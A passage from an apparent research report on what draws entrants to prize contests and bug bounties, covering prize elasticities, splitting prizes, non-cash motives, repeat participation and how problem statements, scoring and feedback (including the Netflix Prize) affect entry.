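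Even the lower figure is uncertain, since the analysis gives no margin of error and does not adjust for the subject or difficulty of the competition. It also counts submissions, not teams, and a Kaggle team can submit many times. A larger prize could therefore raise the total by persuading the same teams to keep refining their models, without attracting new teams.

Better estimates come from bug bounties, which companies pay to outside researchers who report security flaws in their software. Unlike a contest with one winner, these programmes pay for each new flaw. *Hacking for Good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) uses records from HackerOne, a platform that runs such programmes for many companies. To separate the effect of the bounty from the difficulty of finding flaws, it uses instrumental variables, a method that relies only on variation in bounties that comes from outside causes. It estimates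 that the elasticity of reports with respect to the bounty is between 0.1 and 0.2 at the median, so doubling the bounty would bring 7% to 15% more reports. It also finds that new programmes reduce the number of reports to existing ones, which suggests that companies are partly competing for the same people.

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) examines what happened when Google raised its rewards. Across all flaws, the elasticity of monthly reports was 0.206, so doubling the average payment went with about 20% more reports. The elasticity was significantly higher for the most valuable flaws. Rewards on Taskcn similarly had more effect on valid translations than on machine-made ones, so in both cases money had the most effect on the entries sponsors wanted most.

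Some researchers have concluded from low elasticities that money is not the most important reward. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) uses Sridhar and Ng's estimate to argue that reputation matters more to researchers. It also argues that if a platform's rules against spam make reporting more burdensome, companies cannot expect to recover the lost reports by paying more. The estimate supports the second conclusion more directly than the first, because a shortage of people with the necessary skills would also keep the elasticity low, even if all of them worked only for money.

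### One prize or several

A sponsor with a fixed budget can also try to attract more entrants by splitting it into several prizes. In the simplest entry model, this doesn't change how many people enter. Ten solvers with equal chances each win $500 on average, whether there is one prize of $5,000 or five of $1,000. Splitting the money can attract more people if they dislike risk or if their chances are unequal.

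In the earlier example of a $5,000 bounty with a strong favourite, only the expert entered. If the sponsor instead offers two $2,500 prizes and nobody can win both, one weaker solver can also enter and be sure of a prize whenever the sponsor pays. With a 50% chance of payment, that solver expects $1,250, which covers $1,000 worth of work. A third solver would still expect too little to enter. Splitting the prize doubles the number of entrants to two, but neither has to beat the other to win a prize.

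Theorists disagree about the general case. Gersbach and colleagues cite Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016), who find that several equal prizes bring the most participation, and Sarne and Lepioshkin (2017), who find that a single prize does.

*The Creativity Contest*, by Bol, LaViers and Sandvik, tested this on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's market for small online jobs. The researchers invited 941 experienced workers to suggest questions that would reveal whether people taking a survey were paying attention. Half the workers could compete for one prize of $100, and the other half for ten prizes of $10. The ten prizes drew 276 ideas from 123 people, and the single prize drew 251 ideas from 105.

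That is 17% more people for the same money, but with about 470 workers invited to each version, a gap of 18 people would arise by chance roughly one time in six. The ideas submitted for the ten small prizes were also about 8% less novel and less creative on average, and people put less effort into them. The choice of judges had a larger effect on the number of ideas. Workers submitted 308 ideas when other workers would judge them and 219 when the judges were researchers who post such jobs, although almost the same number of people took part (117 and 111).

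*The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance* (Graff Zivin and Lyons, 2020) reports a different result from a contest with more at stake. The researchers worked with the Mexican office of Thermo Fisher, a life sciences company. Entrants had one weekend to build software that would help small clinics and laboratories share expensive medical equipment. 184 people signed up, 93 on their own and the rest in 39 teams. The researchers randomly divided these 132 competitors into two equal groups. One group competed for a single prize of $15,000, about 79% of a software developer's annual income in Mexico. The other competed for ten prizes totaling the same amount, from $6,000 for first place to $600 for each of the last six.

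About a third of the competitors in each group submitted something. Most people in both groups said afterwards that they preferred several prizes, but this did not make them more likely to finish. The single prize produced work that ranked almost 25% higher for novelty. It also drew about 50% more submissions from teams, while people working alone submitted equally often under both arrangements. The team result is tentative because there were only 39 teams.

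The experiment cannot show whether several prizes would have persuaded more people to sign up, because the advertisements gave the total prize money but not how it would be divided. Competitors learned that only when the contest began, after they had set aside the weekend. Someone still deciding whether to give up a weekend for a one-in-sixty chance of winning might well choose differently from someone who has already committed to it.

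Records of people who viewed a contest but did not enter bear more directly on that decision. Kireyev (2020), in *Markets for ideas*, used them to build a statistical model of a platform where companies such as Google and General Electric ask the public for ideas. The data covered 181 contests between 2011 and 2015, with 8,875 participants. He could then simulate how the same people would have responded to other prizes.

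In *The Secret to Successful Crowdsourcing Contests?*, his summary for general readers in INSEAD Knowledge, Kireyev says most sponsors would get more and better entries by awarding prizes to 20–30% of the expected number of entries, with no more than one prize per person. Offering three or four prizes instead of two made little difference. A sponsor expecting 50 entries would need ten to fifteen prizes, worth $333 to $500 each if $5,000 were split equally. He also warns that too many prizes would make each one too small to be worth working for.

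His results come from simulations, so they depend on the model's assumptions about why people left without entering. They also come from contests for ideas, where a sponsor can use several good answers. A sponsor who needs a single correct proof may have no second-best entry to reward. Splitting the money would then mean paying for partial progress, which lowers the acceptance standard as well as adding prizes. If more people entered, nobody could tell which change had attracted them.

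### What a larger prize buys

The available elasticities all lie well below 1. They come from quite different kinds of work.

| Work | Prize | What the researchers counted | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation on Taskcn | $15 or $44, set at random | All submissions | 0.3 |
| Translation on Taskcn | $15 or $44, set at random | Valid submissions | 0.6 |
| Programming on Taskcn | $15 or $44, set at random | All submissions | 0.4 |
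| Programming on Taskcn | $15 or $44, set at random | Valid submissions | 0.5 |
| Finding security flaws, HackerOne | Payment for each new flaw | Reports | 0.1–0.2 |
| Finding security flaws, Google | Payment for each new flaw | Reports | 0.2 |
| Data prediction on Kaggle | Cash prizes set by sponsors | Submissions, many per team | 0.17 |

If an elasticity between 0.2 and 0.6 also held for a $5,000 bounty, doubling the prize would bring between 15% and 50% more entries. To double the number of entries, the sponsor would have to raise the prize to between $16,000 and $160,000.

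When the elasticity is below 1, a sponsor gets more entries by splitting the same budget over several questions. On Taskcn, three translation tasks at 100 yuan each would have drawn about nine valid entries in total, compared with about six for one task at 300 yuan. The gain would be smaller if the questions competed for the same few people, as the programmes on HackerOne seem to. Splitting the budget also means fewer attempts at each question, which matters if one question is far more important than the rest.

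None of these estimates comes from theoretical research with a prize of several thousand dollars. The closest match is InnoCentive's written problems, for which there is no reliable elasticity. An elasticity also describes a percentage change, so it is no help when a contest has no entrants. The professional in the earlier example, who needed at least $15,000, would not enter if the prize rose from $5,000 to $10,000, but might if it rose to $16,000. Liu and colleagues could not observe such a threshold because each of their 148 tasks drew at least one submission.

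## What besides money makes people enter, and enter again?

InnoCentive entrants earned modest sums on average and usually nothing, so many probably wanted something besides the award. They may have enjoyed the problem or learned from it. Contests can also bring a reputation, a job, publicity for a product, or the satisfaction of helping with a problem the entrant cares about.

Losers can enjoy the work and learn from it as much as winners do, so those benefits don't shrink as more people enter. Publicity goes mostly to winners, so it works like extra prize money. The $5,000 bounty with an even chance of payment and a $1,000 entry cost supported 2.5 entrants. It would support five if every entrant got $500 worth of enjoyment, or 3.75 if instead the winner alone got publicity worth $2,500.

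Reputation can be partly a financial motive. Employers commonly use TopCoder's ratings when hiring, so a programmer can benefit from a good performance that wins no prize money.

People's motives for entering can be mixed. Brabham (2010) interviewed 17 members of Threadless, a company that runs T-shirt design contests. According to the summary by Wang, Javadi Khasraghi and Schneider in *What Sustains Individuals’ Participation in Crowdsourcing Contests?*, members wanted money, better creative skills and freelance work, and they also talked about love of the community and addiction. Interviews like these do not show how many people would have stayed away without each benefit.

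### What InnoCentive's entrants said

Lakhani and colleagues asked InnoCentive entrants to rate 16 reasons for submitting a solution, from "not true at all" to "very true". They combined ten answers into two scores, one for enjoyment and challenge and one for social and career reasons, such as professional reputation and pressure from colleagues. The table shows how the odds of winning differed for entrants who rated a reason one standard deviation higher.

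| Reason for submitting | Difference in the odds of winning | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment and challenge | 95% higher | 0.002 |
| Having free time | 75% higher | 0.017 |
| Winning the award money | 65% higher | 0.019 |
| An unsatisfactory job | 12% lower | 0.64 |
| Social and career reasons | 33% lower | 0.07 |
| Beating other solvers | 33% lower | 0.09 |

Lakhani and colleagues conclude that enjoyment had a stronger effect than money, but the gap is well within the margin of error. The negative results for career reasons and for beating others are also weak. Timing is also a problem, because entrants answered after submitting, and the researchers asked past winners about a winning entry. People may remember work as more enjoyable when it ended in a $25,000 award.

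The survey also covers only people who submitted something. More than 13,000 people opened a problem on InnoCentive without submitting anything, and nobody asked them why. If most of them left because they had no free time, the entrants would mostly be people with time to spare, and a sponsor could not learn from their answers how many more people would enter if the deadline were later.

Surveying only entrants can also create misleading patterns. Someone who finds a problem dull will enter only if they badly want the money, while someone who loves it may enter without caring about the money. Entrants who love the problem could therefore seem less interested in money than other entrants, even if the two are unrelated among everyone who read the problem. To find out what would attract the people who read it but didn't enter, a sponsor has to ask them or vary what it offers.

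### Medals against money

The Royal Agricultural Society of England offered medals and cash at its annual shows, where inventors competed with ploughs, reapers and steam engines. It announced the prizes a year ahead. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2011), Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas collected records of 15,032 entries between 1839 and 1939 and studied how the number of entrants in each category of machinery changed with the prizes on offer.

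Brunt and colleagues found that each additional medal was associated with 12% more entrants, while doubling the prize money was associated with only 7% more. Doubling the number of cash prizes while keeping their average value the same was associated with about 23% more entrants, but a higher average value was associated with slightly fewer. The researchers conclude that inventors wanted the award itself more than the cash.

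However, inventors had commercial reasons to want a medal. The cash covered only about a third of the price of one winning machine, and manufacturers complained in 1848 that even winners lost money by competing. But half the shows drew at least 100,000 visitors, and a medal was good advertising. If a medal helped a manufacturer sell twenty more ploughs, he was still being paid for winning, but by customers instead of the society. Someone who proves a theorem has no product to sell, although the proof may help them get a job or a grant.

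The estimate for gold medals is less secure than the one for silver. A gold medal was associated with 53% more entrants, but the society announced only 16 in the years studied, six of them for harvesting machinery, and it tended to offer cash in the same categories. When Brunt and colleagues account for the cash, the estimate falls to about 22% and is no longer statistically significant. Silver medals were much more common, and each was associated with about 9% more entrants, with or without accounting for cash.

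The society may also have offered more prizes in fields that were already attracting inventors. This was less of a problem between 1856 and 1872, because the society rotated the prize categories on a fixed three-year schedule. Doubling the prize money in that period was associated with about 12% more entrants, and silver medals had no detectable effect. The estimate for gold medals was 144%, but most of it again disappeared after adjusting for cash. It stayed large only when Brunt and colleagues adjusted for the previous year's entries and attendance instead of for each year separately. During the rotation, medals were more strongly associated with patenting than money was, so the evidence for them in those years comes more from inventions than from entries.

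In *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation*, a review for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022) conclude that prestige is a stronger incentive than money. They concentrated on large prizes, and one of them agreed in the online discussion of the review that money might matter more for small, unglamorous ones. A $5,000 bounty from a little-known sponsor offers a winner much less prestige than a famous prize does.

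Inventors also weigh honour against their other options. *Prestige and Profit* examines several thousand prizes that the Royal Society of Arts offered between 1750 and 1850, some in cash and some honorary. Inventors with something valuable to sell usually patented it instead of competing for a prize. The society at first refused to reward patented inventions, so competing could mean giving up a patent. The agricultural society let inventors have both a patent and a prize.

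Kaggle awards medals to many more teams than it pays, and the medals count towards titles such as Master and Grandmaster. Its prizes range from $500,000 down to nothing, and its competitions for beginners generally carry neither cash nor medals. People enter those anyway, presumably for practice or fun. So a contest can attract entrants without paying them, at least when the task is easy to start and useful to learn from. It's unclear from this how many people would spend weeks on an unfamiliar research problem for a medal.

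### Cash and a taste for competition

Some people like competing and others don't, so the contest itself can attract people or put them off. In *The Confederacy of Heterogeneous Software Organizations and Heterogeneous Developers*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2012) measured how much this matters on TopCoder. They recruited 1,040 developers for a ten-day contest to write an algorithm for NASA that would choose the contents of a medical kit for space missions.

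The researchers ranked the developers by skill, paired neighbours in the ranking and randomly put one member of each pair in a "sorted" group. They asked only the sorted developers whether they would rather compete alone or in a team. About half preferred to compete alone and about a third preferred a team. Sorted developers got the arrangement they preferred, or a team if they were undecided, and the other member of each pair got the same arrangement. Everyone then worked in virtual rooms of twenty people. Some rooms each had a $1,000 prize, and the best entry overall could win another $1,000 and a place at a space shuttle launch.

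| Average hours worked | Arrangement assigned without asking | Preferred arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Competing alone | 6.6 | 14.9 |
| Working in a team of five | 9.0 | 11.6 |

*High Incentives, Sorting on Skills* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) reports that, among people competing alone, those who had chosen to do so worked more than twice as long as equally skilled people who had not been given the choice. Their problem-solving performance also doubled, entirely because of the extra hours. A $1,000 prize for the room added about nine hours per person, roughly the same effect as a taste for competition. By these estimates, developers who wanted to compete alone would have worked about eleven hours each even in a room without its own prize.

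Developers reported their own hours, and being asked for a preference might have made some of them more motivated. Boudreau and Lakhani looked for this effect among people who had no strong preference and found none, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule it out.

The experiment measured effort rather than entry, because all the developers had volunteered before they knew whether their room would have a cash prize. *From Crowds to Collaborators* (Boudreau, Gaule and colleagues, 2014) studied both. According to Wang and colleagues, it found that cash was related to how much effort people made but not significantly related to whether they took part.

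A third of the sorted developers preferred a team, even though TopCoder's usual contests are individual. People who dislike competing alone are probably more common among researchers who have never joined a contest site than on TopCoder. Some might work on a question with colleagues for months but ignore the same question if a sponsor made it a contest.

### Who comes back

Most people who enter online contests soon stop. *The Hidden Pitfall of Innovation Prizes* (Hofstetter, Zhang and Herrmann, 2017) reports that 65% of contributors to innovation platforms do not come back more than twice, and most of the others quit after a few tries. A sponsor who runs a series of contests therefore has to keep finding new entrants or persuade earlier ones to return.

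In *Successive Open Innovation Contests and Incentives*, the same researchers tested whether the prizes affect this by inviting people to two contests in a row. In the first contest, half competed for a single prize and half for the same total split among the top 20. The single-prize group produced better ideas in that contest, but only 37% of them took part in the second, compared with 50% of the other group. In the second contest, the group that had competed for several prizes produced the better ideas. People who had won nothing in the first contest also made less effort in the second and submitted fewer ideas.

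The extra prizes were especially good at bringing back people who had done well. With a single prize, someone who comes second gets the same as someone who comes last and may see no point in trying again.

Records from Atizo, a platform where companies ask the public for ideas, showed a similar pattern across more than 260 contests and about 6,000 participants. The companies chose their own prizes, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment, but it shows that the pattern also occurs in ordinary commercial contests.

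Hofstetter and colleagues think winning a prize encourages people to return because they take it as a sign that they are good at the work. If so, a sponsor could get some of the same benefit without paying more. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which solvers felt rewarded when a sponsor gave them feedback, even if the sponsor had not chosen their solution. In a randomised experiment at Wikipedia, purely symbolic awards made new volunteer editors more likely to stay, and the effect lasted for the following year. These editors were not competing for money, so the result may not fully apply to people who have just lost a cash contest.

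Wang and colleagues measured how many days Kaggle competitors waited before entering another competition. They studied 875 people who had entered at least two of 23 competitions held between April 2015 and August 2016. People came back sooner if they had ranked well last time, or if the next competition had a larger prize or fewer competitors. A prize $100,000 larger was associated with a gap about 22% shorter, a small effect for that much money.

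Long-standing users took longer to return, perhaps because experience had made them choosier. People also took longer to return when competitions lasted longer. Wang and colleagues suggest burnout as the reason, but people busy with one long competition may have had no time for another. Neither the votes people received for sharing code nor the size of their last team had a detectable effect on how soon they returned.

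The study left out anyone who entered only once, so it shows what brought regular competitors back sooner but not why others left for good. A poor result might delay one person's return by a month and end another's interest in Kaggle, but the data would include only the first person.

Losing entrants matters more when few people are qualified to enter. Kaggle can replace a thousand people who leave, but a sponsor of theoretical research may already have reached most of the people who could contribute. This may be one reason the AI Alignment Prize, a series of contests that began in 2017, drew fewer entries in its later rounds.

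### Can a small payment put people off?

Some psychologists argue that paying people for something they enjoy can make them enjoy it less. If they are right, a small prize might attract fewer people than no prize.

Suppose the programmer from the earlier example enjoys a problem so much that working on it is worth $900 to her. The work takes $800 worth of her time, so she would do it without a prize. A one-in-ten chance of $5,000 adds $500. But if the prize makes the work feel like a job and cuts her enjoyment to $200, the total falls to $700 and she stays out. A $500 prize at the same odds would add only $50, so a drop in enjoyment of just over $150 would keep her out. If a payment of any size spoils the enjoyment, small prizes are the most likely to backfire.

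The clearest evidence that cash can discourage people comes from blood donation, not contests. *Cash or Non-Cash?* (Riedl, Füller and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which offering cash made people less willing to donate, while a voucher of the same value did not. The paper also describes research on rewards and creativity as contradictory, with some studies finding that rewards reduce creative performance and others that they improve it.

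Most of the evidence from contests suggests that prizes increase effort. The room prizes on TopCoder increased the hours people worked. *Does Workplace Competition Increase Labor Supply?* (Miller, Petrie and Segal, 2019) found that most people in a field experiment worked longer than they had to even without a financial incentive. Adding a tournament prize still increased their working time and effort by more than 80%, and effort was similar when the prize was low. If the money made the work less enjoyable for anyone, its appeal more than made up for that.

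But these people had already agreed to take part, and displacement might instead stop someone from entering. The Taskcn experiment measured entry, but every task paid something, so it could not show how entry changes when a sponsor goes from paying nothing to paying a little. The agricultural records are poor evidence that money put inventors off. They show slightly fewer entrants where cash prizes were larger on average, but that relationship disappears in the years when the society rotated its categories.

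A better test would randomly assign people to see the same problem with either no prize or a small one, and count who enters. If people care about the problem, the researchers would also need to count work that isn't submitted. Someone who wants AI systems to be safe can publish a proof without entering a contest, so a bounty might attract an entry based on research that would have happened anyway, or discourage someone from entering who still does the research.

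A sponsor who worries about discouraging volunteers can let them choose their reward. Riedl and colleagues offered more than 1,000 people in a non-profit contest a choice of six rewards. Cash was the most popular reward, at 28%, but 49% chose a non-cash reward and 23% made no choice. In a later randomised experiment, giving people a choice between cash and a donation improved the quality of their ideas but not their effort. People who chose cash had lower-quality ideas, and people who chose the donation made less effort. Different kinds of people may have chosen each reward, so neither difference shows that the reward changed how anyone worked.

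A choice of rewards is less useful when everyone wants the same thing. When Riedl and colleagues repeated the test with gig workers, who were on the site to earn a living, they found no interest in non-cash rewards and no benefit from offering them. People also made less effort for a for-profit organiser than for a non-profit one, and less still when the for-profit organiser offered something other than cash.

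## How does the statement of the problem affect entry and solution?

A sponsor who cannot afford a larger prize can instead rewrite the problem so that entering takes less time. The professional in the earlier example needed 110 hours for the background and 40 for the entry itself, so she would enter only if the sponsor raised the $5,000 bounty to $15,000. If a better explanation cut the background reading to 10 hours, an entry would cost her $2,500 and the original $5,000 would be enough.

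A problem's specification has four parts: background, whether the sponsor has divided the problem into separable pieces, how the sponsor judges success, and whether entrants get feedback before the deadline. Background and the size of the piece mostly affect how much work an entry takes, while clear criteria and feedback mostly affect how well entrants can judge their chance of winning.

### From a firm's problem to a short statement

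The firms that came to InnoCentive were too familiar with their own problems to explain them to outsiders, so InnoCentive's staff helped them write statements of two or three pages that had to make sense to people in many fields. The staff filed each statement under disciplines from a list of about 60. Solvers first saw only an abstract. To read the rest, they had to accept terms on confidentiality and on handing over the rights to a winning solution. An average of 241 people per problem accepted these terms and opened the full statement.

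Jeppesen and Lakhani draw on Herbert Simon's 1973 work to explain why the statement of a problem matters so much. A problem is well-structured if people know the starting point, the possible steps and the test for a solution, and ill-structured if some of these are missing. Simon thought most real problems were ill-structured until somebody formalised them enough to divide the work among specialists.

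Nickerson and Zenger (2004) used this idea to ask when a firm should look outside for a solution. If a problem separates cleanly into parts, the firm can say what each part must do and let an outsider work on any one of them. If the parts interact in ways nobody yet understands, an outsider's answer to one part may not fit the others. Jeppesen and Lakhani conclude that a firm must state a problem clearly and set criteria for a solution before it can use a market to solve it.

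A clearly stated problem can still be very hard. The longitude prize required finding a ship's position to within one degree, two thirds of a degree or half a degree, which took decades. But the criterion concerned only the result, so either a clock or an astronomical method could qualify.

Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that when nobody solves a problem, the firm may learn that it divided the problem badly or framed it in a way that has no solution. But a firm with no acceptable entries can't easily tell a badly posed problem from one that is too hard for the people who tried it.

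### Taking out the background

A sponsor can sometimes state a problem so that solving it takes almost no specialist knowledge. *Stepwise Distributed Open Innovation Contests for Software Development* describes a contest to speed up part of PLINK, a program geneticists use to look for links between genes and disease. That part performs logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The organisers mentioned the genetics but stated the task in general mathematical terms and converted the sample data into plain numbers.

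The organisers also extracted the one function that did the regression from PLINK's roughly 98,000 lines of code, so that a programmer could run it and understand it quickly. Entries had to match PLINK's results to within 0.1% and run as fast as possible. With the task defined this way, people who had never studied genetics could compete on equal terms with those who had.

A sponsor would have to post both versions of a problem to find out how many entrants this kind of rewriting attracts. The best version may also depend on the reader. In *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Feedback in Ideation Contests*, Jiang and Wang cite a study by Luo and Toubia (2015) of websites that collect ideas from the public. People who knew a lot about the subject preferred abstract help, such as a breakdown of the problem, while those who knew little did better with concrete examples of ideas.

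Some problems are harder to state without their background. Entrants to ARC's contest had to understand the counterexamples it had published, and although ARC could choose how to explain these, it could not replace them with a column of numbers.

### Written answers and laboratory results

The form of the answer also affects how much effort it takes to enter. We estimate from Jeppesen and Lakhani's figures that about 10% of the people who opened a written problem on InnoCentive submitted a solution, compared with about 5% for problems that required laboratory work, counting each person once, under a single problem. After the researchers adjusted for the size of the award and several other differences, the laboratory requirement was still associated with a drop of nearly half in the submission rate.

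Many people who could have described a chemical process presumably had no equipment to test it, but laboratory problems may also have been harder. The adjusted estimate, like the one for award size, probably exaggerates the fall, because entrants who answered the survey had worked on fewer laboratory problems than those who didn't.

A firm that accepts written answers takes back some of the risk that the contest was meant to pass to solvers. It gets more entries to choose from, but it has to do the laboratory work itself, and the winning idea may fail. A sponsor of mathematical work must likewise choose between asking for a complete proof and paying for a promising outline.

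### The Netflix Prize

Netflix ran one of the most precisely specified contests of any size. In 2006 it rented DVDs by post, and its software, Cinematch, recommended films by predicting how many stars a customer would give them. Netflix offered $1 million for predictions 10% more accurate than Cinematch's. The prize was large, but the contest's rules include all four parts of a specification.

Entrants received 100,480,507 ratings that 480,189 anonymous customers had given to 17,770 titles. Netflix (2006) held back another 2.8 million ratings, and entrants had to predict them. It scored the predictions by root mean squared error:

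RMSE = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²).

Squaring the errors makes large misses count for more. If one prediction is wrong by one star and another by three, the average miss is two stars, but the root mean squared error (RMSE) is √((1 + 9)/2), or about 2.24.

Netflix secretly divided the withheld ratings into two halves. A public leaderboard showed each team's lowest error on one half, the quiz set. Scores on the other half, the test set, decided the prize, and only Netflix knew them. Feuerverger, He and Khatri (2012) explain in *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* that this stopped entrants from winning by adjusting their programs to fit the published scores.

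| Predictions | RMSE on the quiz set |
|---|---|
| Average rating for each film | 1.0540 |
| Cinematch | 0.9514 |
| First progress prize, 2007 | 0.8713 |
| Second progress prize, 2008 | 0.8616 |
| 10% better than Cinematch | 0.8563 |
| Winning entry, 2009 | 0.8554 |

According to Slee (2007), someone matched Cinematch within a week, and the leaders were halfway to the 10% target within a month. After a year they had improved on Cinematch by 8.43%. The remaining 1.57 percentage points took almost two more years.

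The annual $50,000 progress prizes helped keep people working. A winner had to beat the previous best by at least 1% and publish the method, which left newcomers less to work out for themselves. In *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, Sill (2010) describes joining in the contest's second year, after leaving a job in finance, and starting by trying to reproduce the first winners' published work. This still took him months because the papers left out details that mattered.

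BellKor, a team of three researchers at AT&T, won the first progress prize. They reported more than 2,000 hours of work, so the prize paid them less than $25 an hour. That is close to the average return on InnoCentive, although BellKor also had a chance at the million dollars.

By the end of the Netflix Prize, 5,169 teams and individuals had submitted predictions. *Netflix Prize contest dramatic finish* (Piatetsky-Shapiro, 2009) reports 44,014 entries, or eight to nine per team. The company's press release (Netflix, 2009) mentions more than 40,000 teams, but that figure probably includes teams that registered and never submitted anything. If so, only about one registered team in eight submitted any predictions.

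Yaser Abu-Mostafa, a Caltech professor who used the contest in his teaching, thought the size of the data set mattered more than the size of the prize, though the prize and the publicity must have attracted many entrants. Researchers in machine learning had rarely had so much data to work with. Entrants also needed no laboratory or knowledge of the film business, and they could learn from the leaderboard whether an idea had worked.

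On June 26, 2009, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of leading teams, passed the 10% mark. Under the rules, everyone else then had 30 days to beat it. By this time, Sill had joined a rival group that offered newcomers two thirds of the prize money, divided according to how much each improved the group's score. A reduction of 0.0001 in the error was worth almost $7,000. The scoring was so exact that strangers could agree on the value of each other's work, which would be much harder for people writing a proof together.

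Sill's group merged with another to form The Ensemble, a team of about 30 that took first place on the leaderboard in the contest's last minutes. The Ensemble tied with BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos at 0.8567 on the hidden test set, but lost because it had submitted its entry 20 minutes later.

Netflix also chose its acceptance standard well, or was lucky. Feuerverger and colleagues think the required 10% improvement was close to the best anyone could have achieved with these data. If Netflix had required 12%, the same people might have done the same work and won only the progress prizes.

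Netflix used less of the result than the publicity suggested. According to a later company blog post quoted in Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million*, Netflix took two of the 107 algorithms in BellKor's entry for the first progress prize, worth $50,000, adapted them to handle more than five billion ratings, and put them into service. These are the only parts it is known to have kept in service. Netflix tested some of the later methods but decided that the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work. By then it was also moving from DVDs to streaming, where customers choose something to watch immediately and can easily give up on it.

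### A scored problem and an open question

A precise score can also work with a small prize. *Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems* (2013) describes a contest in which Karim Lakhani and several other researchers offered about $6,000 for a program to label how segments of genes had recombined in human T cells, which are part of the immune system. They ran it for two weeks on TopCoder, whose members were mostly programmers with no training in biology. *Changing the rules of the game* reports that some entries ran more than 1,000 times faster than existing methods, and that some came close to the highest accuracy possible on the test data.

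The researchers had turned a question about the immune system into one about matching and labelling data, so entrants did not need to know immunology and a computer could score every entry. *Advancing computational biology and bioinformatics research through open innovation competitions* describes three more contests in which programmers improved on established algorithms for biological data.

*Experiments in Open Innovation at Harvard Medical School* (Guinan, Boudreau and Lakhani, 2013) describes a 2010 contest in which the school asked for research questions instead of answers. According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard researchers experiment with open innovation*, the question was "What do we not know to cure Type I diabetes?" According to the call for entries printed in Harvard Gazette (2010), people did not need the expertise or the laboratory to investigate their own suggestions. InnoCentive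 also listed the contest, and SciStarter's *Harvard scientists want your thoughts on how to improve Type 1 Diabetes* advertised a $5,000 award.

No computer could score the contest's answers, and nobody could have described a winning one beforehand. Yet the contest drew 150 ideas, about fifteen times as many submissions as an average InnoCentive challenge. The invitation reached more than 250,000 people, according to the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review, so the contest received fewer than one idea for every 1,600 people invited.

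The diabetes contest shows that people will enter without clear criteria if entering takes little enough work. If 150 ideas have equal chances of winning $5,000, each is worth about $33 on average. That is reasonable pay for someone who spends half an hour writing down a hunch they already had, and many entrants probably also cared about the disease. The immunology contest required much more work, but programmers could test their progress and had little biology to learn.

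The contests differed in their audiences and prizes as well as their instructions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of clear criteria on entry. The difference in what the sponsors received is clearer. The immunologists got working programs and knew how good they were, while Harvard got suggestions, had to choose 12 by judgment, and then had to find researchers to pursue them. Guinan and colleagues think some proposals would have been lost in an ordinary grant review.

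A bounty for theoretical research can easily combine the disadvantages of both contests. It may ask for weeks of work when the sponsor cannot say exactly what will qualify for payment. Many more people might enter if the sponsor asked for only a page of ideas, but those ideas might not be much use.

### Feedback before the deadline

Sponsors who can't describe what they want may still recognise it and say so during the contest. In Jiang and Wang's model of design contests, a comment on one entry gives all the solvers a rough indication of the sponsor's private tastes. The solvers become more confident that further work will produce something the sponsor likes, so they do more of it.

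Jiang and Wang then examined 9,771 logo contests on Zhubajie, a Chinese website where everyone can see the entries and the sponsor's comments. The records fit the model's prediction that more feedback goes with more effort. But sponsors choose when to comment, and promising designs may encourage them to write more, which could explain part of the relationship.

A field experiment by Wooten and Ulrich (2017) avoids this problem. As Jiang and Wang summarise it, the researchers compared contests with honest ratings, random ratings and no ratings. Honest ratings increased participation and improved the average entry, but could lower the quality of the best entries. Entries became more alike in quality as the contest went on. A sponsor who needs one excellent answer might therefore do better without feedback, even though most entries would be worse.

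Learning their rank can also discourage people, much as the planted translations did on Taskcn. The Netflix leaderboard carried the same risk, but a team that fell behind could keep improving its entry for years or join a stronger team. In INFORMS's *Predictive Modeling* (2012), Margit Zwemer, who worked for Kaggle, argues that live scores push competitors to find improvements because they know somebody else has found one. She was promoting her employer's product, and the improved entries would not have included people who gave up after seeing the scores.

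For a theoretical problem, useful feedback might point out a gap in an argument while there is still time to repair it. Organizers could give this feedback without showing anyone else's entry, but they would need an expert to read drafts, which may cost more than a small prize.

### Guaranteeing the prize

A sponsor can also reduce uncertainty by guaranteeing that someone will be paid. The $5,000 bounty that supported 2.5 entrants at an even chance of payment would support five with a guarantee, but the sponsor's expected payout would also double, from $2,500 to $5,000. Raising the prize to $10,000 without a guarantee would have the same effect on the number of entrants and the expected payout.

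The guarantee becomes the better choice when solvers underestimate their chance of being paid. If they put it at 10%, as in the earlier example, a guarantee would raise the number of entrants from 0.5 to five while still only doubling the expected bill. Doubling the prize would raise the number only to one.

The drawback of guaranteeing the prize is that the sponsor may have to pay for a poor entry. A guarantee also removes the acceptance standard that gave weak entrants a reason to stay away. This matters less for a logo than for a proof, because a company needs a logo and can use the best one it gets, while the best of ten failed proofs may be worth nothing.

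Netflix planned to guarantee the prizes in its second contest, in which teams would predict the tastes of customers who had rated few or no films. The company and its judges had little idea how accurate such predictions could be, so they set no accuracy target and planned to pay $500,000 to the leading team after six months and another $500,000 after eighteen. Netflix cancelled the contest because of fears that people could identify customers from the data, so nobody found out whether the guarantee would have changed who entered.

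### What precision costs

Entrants work on whatever the sponsor scores, which may differ from what the sponsor needs. While the Netflix Prize was still running, Slee argued that putting the best films first may matter more than predicting every rating accurately, because a customer sees only a few recommendations at a time. Under the contest's rules, a better prediction for a film that a customer would never choose could count as much as one for a film at the top of the list.

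The score also rewarded complexity. The Ensemble combined thousands of models, and Sill describes its best solution as a blend of blends of blends of blends. He worried that the team wouldn't be able to reconstruct it if they won. Keeping the test set hidden prevented entrants from exploiting the published scores, but a tiny gain in accuracy still wasn't worth the trouble of running such a system.

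When Abu-Mostafa set the Netflix problem for his class, he planned to combine the students' programs, and ten versions of the same good method would have added little. To encourage variety, he graded each team on how much its program improved the combined result. Students then had a reason to try methods that looked worse individually but might catch something the others missed. A sponsor could do the same in a contest where entries can be combined and scored, though it is hard to see how this would work for rival attempts at a proof.

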